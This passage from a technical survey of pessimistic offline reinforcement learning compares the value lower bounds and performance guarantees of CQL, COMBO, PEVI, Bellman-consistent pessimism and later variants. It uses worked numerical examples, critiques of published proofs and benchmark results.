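X is the kind of state Yu and colleagues have in mind, since 80% of the recorded episodes pass through it but only 20% of the rollouts do. The backup at X contains a bonus of 0.81. But every path from X continues to W, where π mostly takes the action that is rare in the data, and the average penalty of 1.68 there outweighs the bonus. In the two-step problem, the episode ended at X, so nothing offset the bonus.

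The negative average corresponds to an overestimate of a single action. COMBO gives the same bonus to the common final action at W and to L at S0. It overestimates the action at W by 0.81, because the episode ends there and no later value offsets the bonus. For L, the low value of X more than cancels the bonus, so the learned value is 0.06 too low.

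## Confidence sets: pessimism at every state or only at the start

CQL and COMBO set their penalties by comparing distributions, without regard to how many samples support each backup. In the two-step example, ten noisy rewards made state Y look better than it was, yet CQL's Equation 2 subtracted nothing there. Methods from statistical theory start instead from the uncertainty of the estimates. Pessimistic value iteration subtracts that uncertainty at every state-action pair, while Bellman-consistent pessimism computes only the lowest plausible value at the start of the episode.

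### Subtracting uncertainty at every pair

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, study episodes of exactly H steps, with no discounting and rewards between 0 and 1. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), works backwards from the last step. At step h it does the following:

1. Estimate the backup of the next step's learned values V̂ from the data.
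2. Subtract an uncertainty term Γ(s,a) at every pair.
3. Move any result outside the possible range, which is 0 to H − h + 1, to the nearest limit.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result, and use that result as V̂(s).

The term Γ must be an uncertainty quantifier. This means that, with probability at least 1 − ξ,

|estimated backup − exact backup| ≤ Γ(s,a)

for every state, action and step at once. Both backups apply to the learned V̂, which comes from the same data, so a confidence interval for one fixed function is not enough.

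If Γ meets this condition, the penalty covers the backup error at every state-action pair, including pairs outside the dataset. The penalty-to-gap identity then gives the pairwise bound on the true values of π̂, the policy that the algorithm returns. Clipping at zero needs a separate argument because it can raise an estimate. The inequality in Jin and colleagues' main text does not cover this case, but the conclusion still holds because an exact backup of non-negative values and rewards is never negative.

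The main result concerns the policy's performance. Let ι(s,a) be the exact backup of V̂ minus Q̂(s,a), which is the net amount that the algorithm has subtracted. For any starting state s, the loss compared with the optimal policy π* is

V\*(s) − V^π̂(s) = −E_π̂[Σ ι] + E_π\*[Σ ι] + E_π\*[Σ (Q̂ averaged over π\* − Q̂ averaged over π̂)]

where each sum runs over the steps of an episode. The last term cannot be positive, because π̂ always takes the action with the highest Q̂. With a valid Γ, ι lies between 0 and 2Γ, so the term with E_π̂ cannot be positive either. This leaves

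V\*(s) − V^π̂(s) ≤ 2 E_π\*[Σ Γ(s_h,a_h)]

The loss depends only on the uncertainty along the optimal policy's path, even if the data contain little information about other actions. Without pessimism, the E_π̂ term could be large because π̂ favours overestimated actions. Jin and colleagues call this effect spurious correlation.

The proof only needs the learned value of π̂ at the starting state to be no higher than its true value, which is a weaker condition than the pairwise bound. By the identity, E_π̂[Σ ι] equals V^π̂(s) − V̂(s), so the term can then be dropped. Bounding every pair guarantees this condition for whichever policy the algorithm returns. It also gives a result for every starting state, so a single policy does well from all the starting states whose optimal paths the data cover.

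In the two-step example, the 50 recorded episodes contain about 40 visits to X and 10 to Y, and the average reward at Y is 1 too high. Suppose Γ is 4/√n, where n is the number of samples of a pair. The learned values are then 4 − 0.63 = 3.37 for X and 7 − 1.26 = 5.74 for Y. At S0, action L gets 2.74 and action R gets 4.47. Every value, including Y's, is at or below the true one. R still ranks above L, so the algorithm chooses the optimal action. The theorem's bound on the loss is 2 × (1.26 + 1.26) = 5.06, although the actual loss is zero.

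For large problems, Jin and colleagues work out Γ for linear Markov decision processes. Each pair has a known feature vector φ(s,a) of length d, and both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear functions of it. Ridge regression then estimates the backup, with the uncertainty term

Γ(s,a) = β √(φ(s,a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s,a))

Here Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the recorded pairs at that step, and β is proportional to dH times a logarithmic factor. The term is large when φ(s,a) points in a direction that few recorded features share. If every pair has its own indicator feature, the formula reduces to β/√(n(s,a) + 1), the usual dependence on sample count.

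With K recorded episodes that cover the optimal path well, the loss is at most of order d^{3/2}H²/√K, up to logarithms. Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on their general bound by more than factors of d and H. The general bound requires no assumption about coverage and lets the data collector choose actions in any way, even adaptively, but it does require linear structure, which is a restrictive assumption.

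### How a bonus can raise an estimate

Outside linear Markov decision processes, a learner usually has a class F of Q-functions it can represent, such as all linear functions of given features. Theorists often assume realizability, which means that F contains the true Q-function, and Bellman completeness, which means that the exact backup of any function in F is also in F. Under completeness, regression within F can estimate the backup.

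Bellman completeness is not enough for PEVI. As Jiang and Xie explain, the algorithm backs up an estimate minus an uncertainty term (called a bonus because online learning algorithms add it). This difference may lie outside F, and completeness only covers backups of functions in F. Theorists therefore often assume that the backup of every possible function is in F. For a linear class, this is equivalent to assuming a linear Markov decision process.

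A two-state problem shows what can go wrong. State A gives a reward of 1 at every step, state B gives −1, and each state always leads back to itself. There is one action, and γ = 0.9, so the true values are 10 and −10. The class F contains the functions that assign some value θ to A and −θ to B. It is Bellman complete because the backup of such a function assigns 1 + 0.9θ to A and −(1 + 0.9θ) to B.

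Suppose all the data come from A. The features of A and B are 1 and −1, so the linear formula assigns both states the same bonus, b. Each regression sets the new θ to 1 + 0.9(θ − b), and repeated updates converge to θ = 10 − 9b. Subtracting the bonus gives learned values of 10 − 10b for A and −10 + 8b for B, which are 0 and −2 when b = 1.

The learned value of B is 8 too high, even though the regression fits the data perfectly and the algorithm subtracts a positive bonus in both states. Lowering A's value lowers θ, which raises B's value by more than the bonus takes away. The bonus isn't a valid uncertainty quantifier here, because the estimated backup at B exceeds the exact one by 1.8b. More data would shrink b and the overestimate, but B's value is too high for any positive b.

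No other function in F could be a per-state lower bound either, because it would need θ ≤ 10 for A and −θ ≤ −10 for B, which together force θ = 10. If F is small, a method that lowers every state's value generally has to leave the class, while one that lowers only the value at the start can stay inside it.

### The lowest plausible value at the start

Bellman-consistent pessimism, which Xie and colleagues introduced, does this by considering every Q-function in F that nearly satisfies the Bellman equation on the data. For a policy π, the mean squared difference between one function f′ and the backup target of another function f is

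L(f′, f, π) = average over the data of [f′(s,a) − r − γf(s′,π)]²

where f(s′,π) is the average of f over π's actions in s′. The obvious test of f is L(f, f, π), but this is positive even for the true Q-function if transitions are random. The noise also depends on f, because a function whose values vary more across next states has noisier targets. To remove it, Xie and colleagues subtract the smallest error that any function in F can achieve on the same targets:

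E(f, π) = L(f, f, π) − min over f′ in F of L(f′, f, π)

The functions with E(f, π) ≤ ε form the version space F_π, a confidence set for the Q-function of π. If all episodes start in s₀, the algorithm solves

π̂ = argmax over π of [min over f in F_π of f(s₀, π)]

The inner minimum is a policy's lowest plausible value, and the algorithm chooses the policy that maximizes it. Assuming a single starting state loses no generality, because an extra first step can draw the real starting state from μ0.

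If the true Q-function of π is in F_π, the inner minimum cannot exceed J(π), so this is an expected-value bound. It does not extend to other states. In the two-state problem, suppose the data leave θ uncertain between 9 and 11. If episodes start in A, the minimum is at θ = 9, which gives A a value 1 too low and B a value 1 too high.

The performance proof bounds the loss J(π) − J(π̂) against any comparison policy π. The set for π̂ contains the true Q-function of π̂, so J(π̂) is at least the lowest plausible value of π̂. Since π̂ maximises the lowest plausible value, this is at least the lowest plausible value of π. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the highest and lowest plausible values of π. Both values come from functions with small Bellman errors on the data, and the identity converts these errors into a difference in value at s₀.

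How well the conversion works depends on coverage. Let C be the largest factor by which the mean squared Bellman error of any function in F can grow when one averages over π's occupancy instead of the data. If rewards are at most R_max and V_max = R_max/(1 − γ), then with high probability the loss is at most of order

(V_max/(1 − γ)) √(C log(|F||Π|/δ)/n)

where n is the number of transitions, |F| and |Π| are the numbers of candidate Q-functions and policies, and δ is the probability of failure. The data need to cover only the comparison policy. When the comparison policy is the behaviour policy itself, C = 1, so the learned policy can be only slightly worse than the one that collected the data.

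If the data cover only part of π's path, the bound has an extra term for the uncovered part, which is small when the plausible Q-functions agree there. The theorem holds for every way of dividing the path into covered and uncovered parts, so the user need not choose a threshold.

Xie and colleagues assume approximate realizability and completeness for every policy in Π. Jiang and Xie show that the version-space method works under weaker assumptions. For most policies, F only needs to contain the true Q-function, which keeps the lowest plausible value below the true one. Completeness is needed only for the comparison policy, whose lower bound must also be close to its true value. But the guarantee covers only the chosen start, while PEVI's covers every starting state.

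The published constants make the tolerance too large to be useful. Even when the true Q-functions are in F, Xie and colleagues set the tolerance ε to 139V_max² log(|F||Π|/δ)/n. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, a million transitions and a log term of 20, this allows a root-mean-square Bellman error of about 5, which is five times the largest reward.

### Averaging features before measuring uncertainty

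If F is linear and Bellman complete, the Bellman error of every function in F is also linear. It can be written as φ(s,a)ᵀw for some vector w, and the identity becomes

f(s₀,π) − J(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) φ̄ᵀw

where φ̄ is the average feature vector over π's occupancy. The error at the start depends on the features only through this average.

Let Σ be the average of φφᵀ over the data, and define the uncertainty of a vector x as √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |φ̄ᵀw| is at most the uncertainty of φ̄ times the root-mean-square Bellman error on the data. PEVI instead subtracts a bonus at each pair, so its loss depends on the average uncertainty of the separate vectors. The triangle inequality relates the two quantities:

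uncertainty of the average vector ≤ average uncertainty of the vectors

Suppose the policy visits two pairs equally often, with features (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). The data contain the features (0.8, 0.06) and (0.8, −0.06) equally often, so they reveal much less about the second coordinate. Then Σ is diagonal with entries 0.64 and 0.0036, and each of the policy's vectors has uncertainty

√(0.64/0.64 + 0.36/0.0036) = √101 ≈ 10.05

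The average vector is (0.8, 0), with uncertainty √(0.64/0.64) = 1. An error in the second weight makes one pair's value too high and the other's too low by the same amount, so it cancels when the values are averaged at the start. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of the uncertainty, so measuring uncertainty after averaging reduces that number by a factor of about 100. If the second coordinate were always zero in the data, the uncertainty of each pair would be infinite, but the uncertainty of the average would still be 1.

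Jiang and Xie show that version-space pessimism benefits from this cancellation. The guarantee for version-space pessimism can be stated in terms of the uncertainty of φ̄, so the data need to cover only the direction of φ̄. PEVI's guarantee requires the data to cover every direction that appears in the comparison policy's features.

The improvement that Xie and colleagues themselves report has a different source. For a linear class that satisfies realizability and completeness exactly, they bound the loss by a constant times

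(V_max/(1 − γ)) √(d log(…)/n) · E_π[√(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ)]

where E_π averages over π's occupancy and the logarithm contains n, δ and limits on the size of the weights. This theorem still averages the separate uncertainties, so in the example it would use 10.05 and not 1. The improvement is in the multiplier, which grows with √d where PEVI's grows with d. The error bound is smaller by a factor of √d, which reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of d.

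PEVI's multiplier is larger because the value function at the next step contains a bonus that depends on a d × d matrix estimated from the same data. The uncertainty term must therefore be valid for every value function that could result, and these have about d² free parameters instead of d. Jin and colleagues note that splitting the data into separate samples can reduce the factor of d in β, so part of the improvement is possible while keeping pessimism at every pair.

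Xie and colleagues claim the factor of d only when the action space is finite and small, and they obtain it by translating PEVI's result from episodes of H steps to the discounted setting. Their conference version had an error in the proof for policies that always take the highest-valued action. Correcting it would have made the bound depend on the number of actions, so they switched to softmax policies, which give every action some probability.

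### Computational cost

Taken literally, Bellman-consistent pessimism requires a search through every policy in Π, with a constrained optimisation over F for each one. Xie and colleagues therefore propose a more practical version, pessimistic soft policy iteration (PSPI). It replaces the constraint with a weighted term, so that for the current policy π_t it finds

f_t = argmin over f in F of [f(s₀, π_t) + λE(f, π_t)]

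In every state, it then multiplies each action's probability by exp(ηf_t(s,a)) and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. After T rounds, it returns a mixture that picks one of the T policies at random at the start of each episode.

This update changes the policy in every state, although f_t is pessimistic only at s₀. Pessimism at s₀ is enough because the proof otherwise requires only that f_t have small Bellman errors along the comparison policy's path, and that the updates in each state do nearly as well as the best fixed choice of actions over the T rounds.

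The practical version has weaker guarantees than the full search. For a general class, its proven bound on the loss falls as n^(−1/5) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving the bound takes 32 times as much data instead of four times. For a linear class, the bound falls as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data.

With linear functions, each step of PSPI is an efficiently solvable convex quadratic problem. The steps are harder to solve with neural networks, because E(f, π) contains its own minimisation, so the learner has to solve a minimax problem. Jiang and Xie describe such problems as difficult to tune. PSPI also has to keep all its earlier Q-functions to compute the current policy.

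A neural-network implementation of PSPI avoids the minimax problem by using ordinary Bellman backups, but Jiang and Xie point out that this breaks the guarantee. In an episode with a fixed number of steps, backups determine the later values before the earlier ones, so pessimism applied at the start has little influence on the later values. The version-space method instead chooses all the values together.

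PEVI fits this backwards order naturally, and its linear regression is easy to replace with a neural network. The uncertainty term is harder to replace, because no method gives reliable error bounds at every input of a neural network. A common substitute applies the linear formula to the network's last-layer features, but the proof does not cover this.

Jiang and Xie also point out that the proofs for both methods assume the learner can adjust the policy separately in each state. In robot control, the policy is usually its own neural network, and improving its actions in one state may worsen them in another. They regard handling such policies efficiently as an open problem.

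### A performance bound for CQL

Besides their bounds on learned values, Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL's policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy, up to an error term, but only for tables of values. In February 2026, *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* gave the first performance bound for CQL with general function classes. The analysis uses an idealised version of the objective:

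f̂ = argmin over f in F of E_D[f(s) − f(s,a)] + λE_D[(f(s,a) − T̂f(s,a))²]

Here f(s) is a soft maximum of f over the actions, and T̂f is the backup of f, estimated by regression over a second class G. Dividing the usual CQL objective by α shows that λ corresponds to 1/(2α), so a large λ means a weak penalty. This version minimises the Bellman error of f itself, whereas practical CQL fits a target from an earlier Q-function.

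The theorem needs five assumptions:

- F contains the optimal Q-function, Q\*. It need not contain the Q-functions of other policies.
- G contains the exact backup of every function in F.
- The data cover the optimal policy. The coverage constant C is the largest ratio of that policy's visit frequency to the data's frequency at any pair.
- The state frequencies in the data are consistent from step to step, as they would be if one policy had collected complete episodes.
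- The return includes a penalty for departing from a reference policy. The penalty is κ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions.

For episodes of H steps, the loss compared with the optimal policy for this penalised return is then, with high probability, at most of order

(H⁴/κ²) [H² log(|F||G|/δ)/(αn) + αHC]

The best value of the coefficient α shrinks as 1/√n, and with that choice the loss falls as √(C/n). If α is fixed, the second part of the bound stays the same however much data the learner has. An α large enough to guarantee a lower bound may therefore be too large for a good performance guarantee.

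The proof's central lemma bounds f̂(s₀) above by the value of the optimal policy plus an error term that depends on n and λ. It does not directly compare f̂(s₀) with the value of the policy that CQL returns. The lemma bounds f̂ only at s₀, and the rest of the proof uses no per-state bound.

This works because CQL's penalty, summed over consistent data, turns into a penalty on the start. When f nearly satisfies the Bellman equation, f(s,a) is close to r + f(s′), so

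E_D[f(s) − f(s,a)] ≈ E_D[f(s) − f(s′)] − E_D[r]

Every state after the first step appears equally often as a current state and as a next state, so those values cancel, leaving f(s₀)/H minus the average reward. Minimising CQL's penalty therefore lowers the value at s₀, although the penalty applies to actions throughout the dataset. The published proof drops the factor 1/H here, which may change the powers of H in the final bound but not how the bound depends on n.

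The bound becomes infinite as κ approaches zero, so it does not cover the unpenalised return. The same paper proves that the remaining assumptions are not sufficient in that case. In its counterexample, one first action leads to a final state where a recorded action gives a reward of 1. The other leads to a final state where the recorded action gives 0, one unrecorded action gives 1 and another gives −2. Both final states have an optimal value of 1, so Q\* is nearly the same for the two first actions, but a learner can safely obtain the reward of 1 only in the first state. If the optimal values of the first actions differ by Δ, and a large layer of intermediate states hides where each action leads, the number of samples needed grows with the smaller of 1/Δ² and the square root of the number of states.

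One difficulty is that a confidence set for Q\* does not give the value of an arbitrary policy. Earlier methods of this kind choose the function with the lowest optimal value at the start, then follow that function's best action. Suppose there is a single decision between actions x and y, and two functions remain plausible. Under the first, x is worth 1 and y is worth 0. Under the second, x is worth 0.49 and y is worth 0.51. The second has the lower optimal value, 0.51, so these methods adopt it and take y, which is worth 0 if the first function is correct. The rule of Xie and colleagues compares the worst case of each action and takes x, which is worth at least 0.49 under either function.

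## Later methods that move, limit or drop the penalty

CQL can push value estimates far below the true values, and the user has to choose the penalty's strength before seeing how the policy performs. Later methods change where the penalty applies, how strong it is or how low it can push a value, and some no longer guarantee a lower bound. Their guarantees often apply to a policy other than the one that is run, or rest on proofs with gaps.

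### Penalising states instead of actions

Conservative state value estimation (CSVE), the method of Chen and colleagues, learns V̂ directly and penalises states. Let d(s) be a state's share of the dataset and q(s) its share of some other distribution that the user chooses. In a table, minimising the CSVE loss gives

V̂_new(s) = T(s) − α [q(s)/d(s) − 1]

where T(s) is the backup computed from the data, averaged over π's actions. States that are more common under q than in the data lose value, and the others gain it.

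Chen and colleagues state that for a large enough α, the average of V̂ over q is at most the true average. This would generalise COMBO's bound by replacing μ0 with q. However, their proof shows only that the average penalty over q is positive in a single backup. By the penalty-to-gap identity, the bound also requires the penalty to be positive on average over the states that π visits after starting from q, and that average can be negative.

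For example, suppose a first state always leads to a second, which always leads back to itself, and each state has one action. With γ = 0.9, a policy that starts in the first state has an occupancy of 0.1 there and 0.9 in the second. Let q be this occupancy, and let the data contain the two states in proportions of 0.05 and 0.95. The penalties are α in the first state and −0.053α in the second. With exact backups, the learned value is 0.53α too low in the first state and 0.53α too high in the second. The average over q is 0.42α too high, so raising α increases the overestimate.

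When q is π's occupancy from μ0, the learned value averaged over μ0 is still a lower bound, because it equals the true value minus α/(1 − γ) times the chi-squared divergence of q from d, which is never negative. CSVE's penalty therefore supports the same kind of bound as COMBO's.

Under a second theorem, which has the same gap, the average of V̂ over dataset states can exceed the true average only by a sampling-error term. The example has no sampling error, yet this average is 0.47α too high. Chen and colleagues describe CSVE's bounds on these states as tighter than CQL's, but CQL's Equation 2 would leave both values in the example exact, because π and π_b agree when there is only one action.

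In the experiments, q comes from a learned model. The algorithm starts in a recorded state, takes π's action and penalises the next state that the model predicts. These one-step predictions do not follow π's occupancy from μ0, so the repaired bound does not cover them. CSVE has no penalty on unfamiliar actions, but it keeps π near the data by training it to imitate recorded actions, with more weight on those that seem better than average. It also adds a bonus for actions whose predicted next state has a high value.

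On 15 D4RL locomotion datasets, CSVE's average score was 74.8, compared with 67.4 for CQL and 76.7 for PBRL, which bases its penalty on disagreement within an ensemble of Q-functions. COMBO's listed average of 64.1 covers only 12 of these datasets, on which CSVE averaged 67.3. When Chen and colleagues gave CQL an imitation-based policy update similar to CSVE's, its average fell to 60.6. That variant lacked CSVE's learned model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of penalising states.

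On 12 datasets for a simulated robot hand, CSVE averaged 53.8 and CQL 40.3. About 40% of this lead comes from one dataset, pen-human, where CSVE scored 106.2 and CQL 37.5.

The COMBO scores in these comparisons are uncertain. Chen and colleagues took them from a later paper, where the walker2d-medium score is 75.5. When they ran COMBO's official code on that dataset with one random seed, they got −0.26.

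### A value for each confidence level

*Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* introduces CCVL, a method that learns a Q-function with an extra input, δ, that sets how cautious the estimate is. Q̂(s,a,δ) is meant to be the highest value that lies below the optimal Q-value with probability at least 1 − δ. The estimate should therefore be a valid lower bound at least 95% of the time when δ = 0.05 and at least 10% of the time when δ = 0.9.

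The simplest version subtracts α√(log(1/δ)/n(s,a)) in each backup, where n(s,a) is the number of recorded samples of action a in state s. For the same number of samples, the penalty at δ = 0.01 is 6.6 times the penalty at δ = 0.9. The published update also searches smaller values of δ for the highest target. This search has no effect when the Q-values are stored in a table, because the estimate and the target both rise with δ, so the highest target is always at the original δ.

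This version bounds the optimal Q-function for each state-action pair, which requires a count for every pair. Neural-network estimates of these counts did not reliably separate recorded actions from unrecorded ones. The experiments therefore use a second version, which multiplies CQL's penalty by √(log(1/δ)/n(s)) and needs only state counts. By its theorem, the highest learned Q-value in each state is at most the optimal value of that state. As in CQL, the required α becomes infinite if π and π_b take the relevant action equally often.

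Both theorems compare the estimate with the value of the best possible policy, which may be much better than the learned one. If the optimal value is 10, the estimate is 5 and the learned policy earns 1, the stated per-state bound holds even though the estimate overstates the learned policy's value. The inequalities inside the proofs would also bound the learned policy's own value, by the same reasoning as for PEVI, if the policy always took the highest-valued action at one fixed δ, but CCVL changes δ as it runs.

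CCVL chooses δ by comparing Q̂ with the rewards and next states it observes after deployment. It aims to favour levels at which the Q-function fits these observations, but the printed formula gives more weight to levels with larger errors, apparently because a minus sign is missing. If the Q-function fits better at a large δ, the policy becomes less conservative and the guarantee behind its values becomes weaker.

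The main experiments use 17 Atari games and three subsets of the data that a DQN agent recorded while learning to play. Each score below is the average of the middle half of the results, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a standard DQN agent scores 100.

| Data | CQL | CCVL, fixed δ | CCVL, adaptive δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% | 56.9 | 56.2 | 59.1 |
| Random 5% | 105.7 | 105.9 | 110.1 |
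| First 10% | 65.8 | 64.7 | 77.8 |

On the first two datasets, the 95% confidence intervals for CQL and adaptive CCVL overlap. Adaptive CCVL clearly outperforms CQL only on the third, which comes from early in the agent's training and so contains worse play. CCVL with a fixed δ did not clearly outperform CQL on any dataset, so the benefit comes from adapting after deployment. An ensemble of ordinary Q-functions with the same kind of adaptation scored 75.3 on the third dataset, nearly as high as adaptive CCVL, but only 15.2 on the first.

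### A floor for later online training

A policy trained offline often continues to learn online, where very low value estimates can make it switch to a worse action. Suppose the policy's usual action is worth 10, but CQL estimates its value as −50. Early in online training, the policy tries a poor action worth 2, and the estimate for that action rises to about 2. The poor action now looks far better than the usual one, so the policy switches to it.

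*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) tested CQL on a simulated task in which a robot picks up an object and places it in a container. CQL's success rate dropped when online training began, then recovered while the Q-values rose to the scale of the true returns.

Their method, Cal-QL, adds a floor to CQL. The floor is V_ref(s), the value of a reference policy, for which they use the behaviour policy. They estimate it by adding up the rewards that the recorded episode earned from that state onwards, so the estimate involves no bootstrapping. The change to the code is a single line. Where CQL pushes down the average of Q(s,a) over π's actions, Cal-QL pushes down the average of

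max(Q(s,a), V_ref(s))

Once Q(s,a) is below the floor, this maximum no longer depends on it, and the downward push stops. The upward push on recorded actions continues. In a table, the new Q-value is the middle one of three numbers:

- T(s,a) − α[π(a|s)/π_b(a|s) − 1], the ordinary CQL update
- V_ref(s), the floor
- T(s,a) + α, the update with only the upward push

If α is large enough, no Q-value ends up below the floor.

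Nakamoto and colleagues describe the learned values as lying between the reference policy's value and the learned policy's value. This is possible only if the learned policy is at least as good as the reference policy in every dataset state. Even then, the floor can violate CQL's per-state bound, for the same reason that clamping can. In the earlier CQL example, two actions make up 80% and 20% of the data, and π picks each half the time. If all true values are 0, CQL learns 0.375α for the common action and −1.5α for the rare one, so the average under π is negative. Cal-QL raises the rare action's value to the floor of 0 but leaves the common action at 0.375α. The average is then about 0.19α, which exceeds the true value of 0 for every positive α.

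The paper's text describes a slightly different rule, in which the downward push stops when the average Q-value over π's actions falls below V_ref(s). Taking the maximum after averaging would implement that rule and preserve the per-state bound if backups are exact and π is at least as good as the reference policy in every state.

The paper's main theorem gives an upper bound on regret for an idealised version of the method, rather than a lower bound on values. Regret is the total return lost during online training compared with an optimal policy. The bound is most useful when the reference policy is close to optimal.

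The experiments cover 11 tasks: four mazes, three kitchen tasks, three robot-hand tasks and one pick-and-place task. Scores are out of 100. Regret runs from 0 to 1, and lower regret is better. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids evaluating actions that are not in the dataset. SAC is a standard online algorithm without a penalty.

| Method | Score before online training | Score after | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
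| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| IQL | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| CQL offline, then SAC | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |

Cal-QL and CQL start with almost the same score overall, so the floor's benefit appears during online training. On the in-hand pen-turning task, CQL fell from 55 to 13, while Cal-QL rose from 79 to 99.

Dropping the penalty when online training begins did worse on average, but the results depended on the task. Combining CQL and SAC this way scored 98 on both medium mazes, the same as CQL, but fell from 71 to 0 on one kitchen task. Hybrid RL, which skips offline training and mixes recorded data into online learning without a penalty, scored 99 on moving a ball with the robot hand, compared with 98 for Cal-QL. It scored 0 on both large mazes, where Cal-QL scored 95 and 90.

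The floor matters most when the data are narrow. Nakamoto and colleagues built a maze dataset in which every episode runs from one fixed start to one fixed goal. On this dataset, CQL's performance dropped when online training began and never recovered, while Cal-QL's did not drop. On a more varied dataset for the same kind of maze, the Q-values almost never fell below the floor, and the two methods performed about equally.

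### Multi-step backups and the mixture policy

Kim and Oh's method, CPQL, keeps CQL's penalty but replaces the one-step backup with Peng's Q(λ). This backup averages targets that use one, two, three or more recorded rewards before switching to π's action. A larger λ gives more weight to targets that use more rewards.

The longer targets contain actions that the behaviour policy π_b chose, and Peng's Q(λ) does not correct for this. The unpenalised backup therefore converges to the Q-function of a mixture policy that follows π_b with probability λ and π with probability 1 − λ at every step. CPQL's per-state bound applies to this mixture. The extra recorded steps do not change how the penalty accumulates, because CQL's penalty averages zero over π_b's actions in every state.

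However, the algorithm trains and runs π, not the mixture. Suppose every episode passes through a state S, which has only one action, and then reaches a state X, where one action gives a reward of 10 and the other gives 0, with no discounting. The behaviour policy picks each action in X half the time, but sampling error elsewhere in training has led π to pick the better one only 10% of the time. With λ = 0.5, the mixture picks the better action 30% of the time. The true value of S is 3 under the mixture and 1 under π.

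With exact backups, CPQL learns a value of 3 − 0.32α for S. At α = 1 this is 2.68, which is a lower bound for the mixture but more than twice π's true value. The learned value is a lower bound for π only if α is at least 6.25.

Kim and Oh also prove that the best mixture is at least as good as the behaviour policy, apart from sampling error. With a single decision, this implies that π is at least as good too, but the implication fails over several decisions because π on its own may reach states that the mixture seldom visits. Running the mixture instead of π would make the guarantee apply to the policy in use, but it would require a model of π_b, which CPQL is designed to avoid estimating.

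The proven threshold for α also grows with λ. With γ = 0.99 and everything else equal, it is about four times as high at λ = 0.5 as at λ = 0. In the experiments, however, CPQL kept high scores at small values of α and was less sensitive to the choice of α than CQL was.

CPQL averages 83.5 across the 15 D4RL locomotion datasets, compared with 74.8 for CSVE and about 67 for CQL. On eight robot-hand datasets, CSVE totals 168.5, CPQL 166.7 and CQL 93.6. CPQL scores higher than CQL on five of six maze datasets, but on antmaze-umaze-diverse it scores 68.6 and CQL scores 84.0. Kim and Oh caution that longer backups can hurt performance when the data are of low quality, in which case setting λ to zero restores the ordinary backup.

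In tests that switched to online training after 250,000 offline steps, a Q-function trained with CPQL avoided the initial drop in performance or recovered from it quickly. Cal-QL also avoided the drop but improved more slowly.

### Bounding errors in both directions

Chen and Chen (2025), in *Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, limit the distance between learned and true values without requiring the learned ones to be lower. Their policy always takes a single action π(s) in each state. The backup has the target

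T(s,a) − υγ[T(s,a) − Q̂(s,π(s))] − γω(π(s) − a)²

where υ and ω are settings that the user chooses. The middle term moves the target towards the current value of the policy's own action. The last term penalises recorded actions that differ from it.

With exact backups, and if the data include the policy's action in every state, one can solve for the result:

Q̂(s,a) = Q(s,a) − υγ[Q(s,a) − V(s)] − γω(π(s) − a)²

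Chen and Chen prove that the learned state value is exact, because both corrections are zero for the policy's own action. The method can overestimate a recorded action that is worse than the policy's, because the middle term raises that action's value. The method therefore has no pairwise bound. The other two bounds hold in this case only because the state values are exact.

The published limit on Q-value errors wrongly implies that Q̂ is exact when ω = 0, because it depends on ω but has no separate term for the correction that υ introduces. Suppose the policy's action is worth 10, a recorded alternative is worth 0, and both end the episode. With γ = 0.99 and υ = 0.004, which satisfies the theorem's conditions, the alternative's learned value is about 0.04 instead of 0. The proof mistakenly treats the difference between the values of two actions as an estimation error for one action. The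 solution above gives the correct limit, which includes υγ times the largest difference between Q(s,a) and V(s).

With sampling error, the learned state value can be too high or too low. Chen and Chen bound the error by γC_T R_max/((1 − γ)²√n), with C_T and n as in CQL's error bound. At γ = 0.99, C_T = 1 and n = 1,000, this is about 313R_max. True values lie within 100R_max of zero, so this bound is too loose to be useful.

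Chen and Chen tested the method on the 15 D4RL locomotion datasets and report that it outperforms strong existing methods, including CQL. In their ablations, stronger constraints made the values more conservative. The implementation trains two Q-functions. It uses the lower value in the ordinary part of the target and the higher value in the correction, a combination the theorems do not cover.

### Averaging over plausible models

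*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* argues for dropping deliberate underestimation. Its method trains a policy to do well on average across many models of the environment that are consistent with the data. The policy has a memory of earlier observations, so it can adapt as they reveal which model fits.

A small example shows why this can help. Suppose the data contain one action, which always gives a reward of 0.3. An untried action is equally likely to give 0 every time or 1 every time. A pessimistic policy treats the untried action as giving 0, so it repeats the recorded action and collects 30 in 100 attempts. A policy with memory can try the other action once and keep using it only if the reward is 1, which collects about 65 on average. If the recorded action gives 0.9, the totals are 90 and about 95, so trying the other action adds much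 less. The paper likewise finds in a bandit problem that the approach is strongest when the data are of low quality.

With good data, a pessimistic policy gives up little average return and avoids trying actions whose value is uncertain. Avoiding them can matter more than the average return if a single bad action could injure a patient or break a robot.

Choosing the policy with the highest average value across plausible models causes no systematic overestimation if the models and their probabilities are right, because that average is then the policy's expected true value given the data. In practice, the models are a group of neural networks, which can share the same mistakes.

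Long simulated rollouts also help because discounting shrinks the effect that an error in the final state's learned value has on the first state's value. At γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 100 at the end of a five-step rollout adds about 95 to the first state's value, but at the end of a 300-step rollout it adds only about 5. The method uses rollouts of up to several hundred steps, far longer than COMBO's.

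Model errors build up over long rollouts. To limit this, the method adapts the length of each rollout and uses layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the model's networks. On the D4RL and NeoRL benchmarks, its returns generally match or exceed those of leading conservative algorithms. It provides none of the three lower bounds, so a high learned value for a policy could be an overestimate or an underestimate.

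## What each bound certifies when policies are evaluated and chosen

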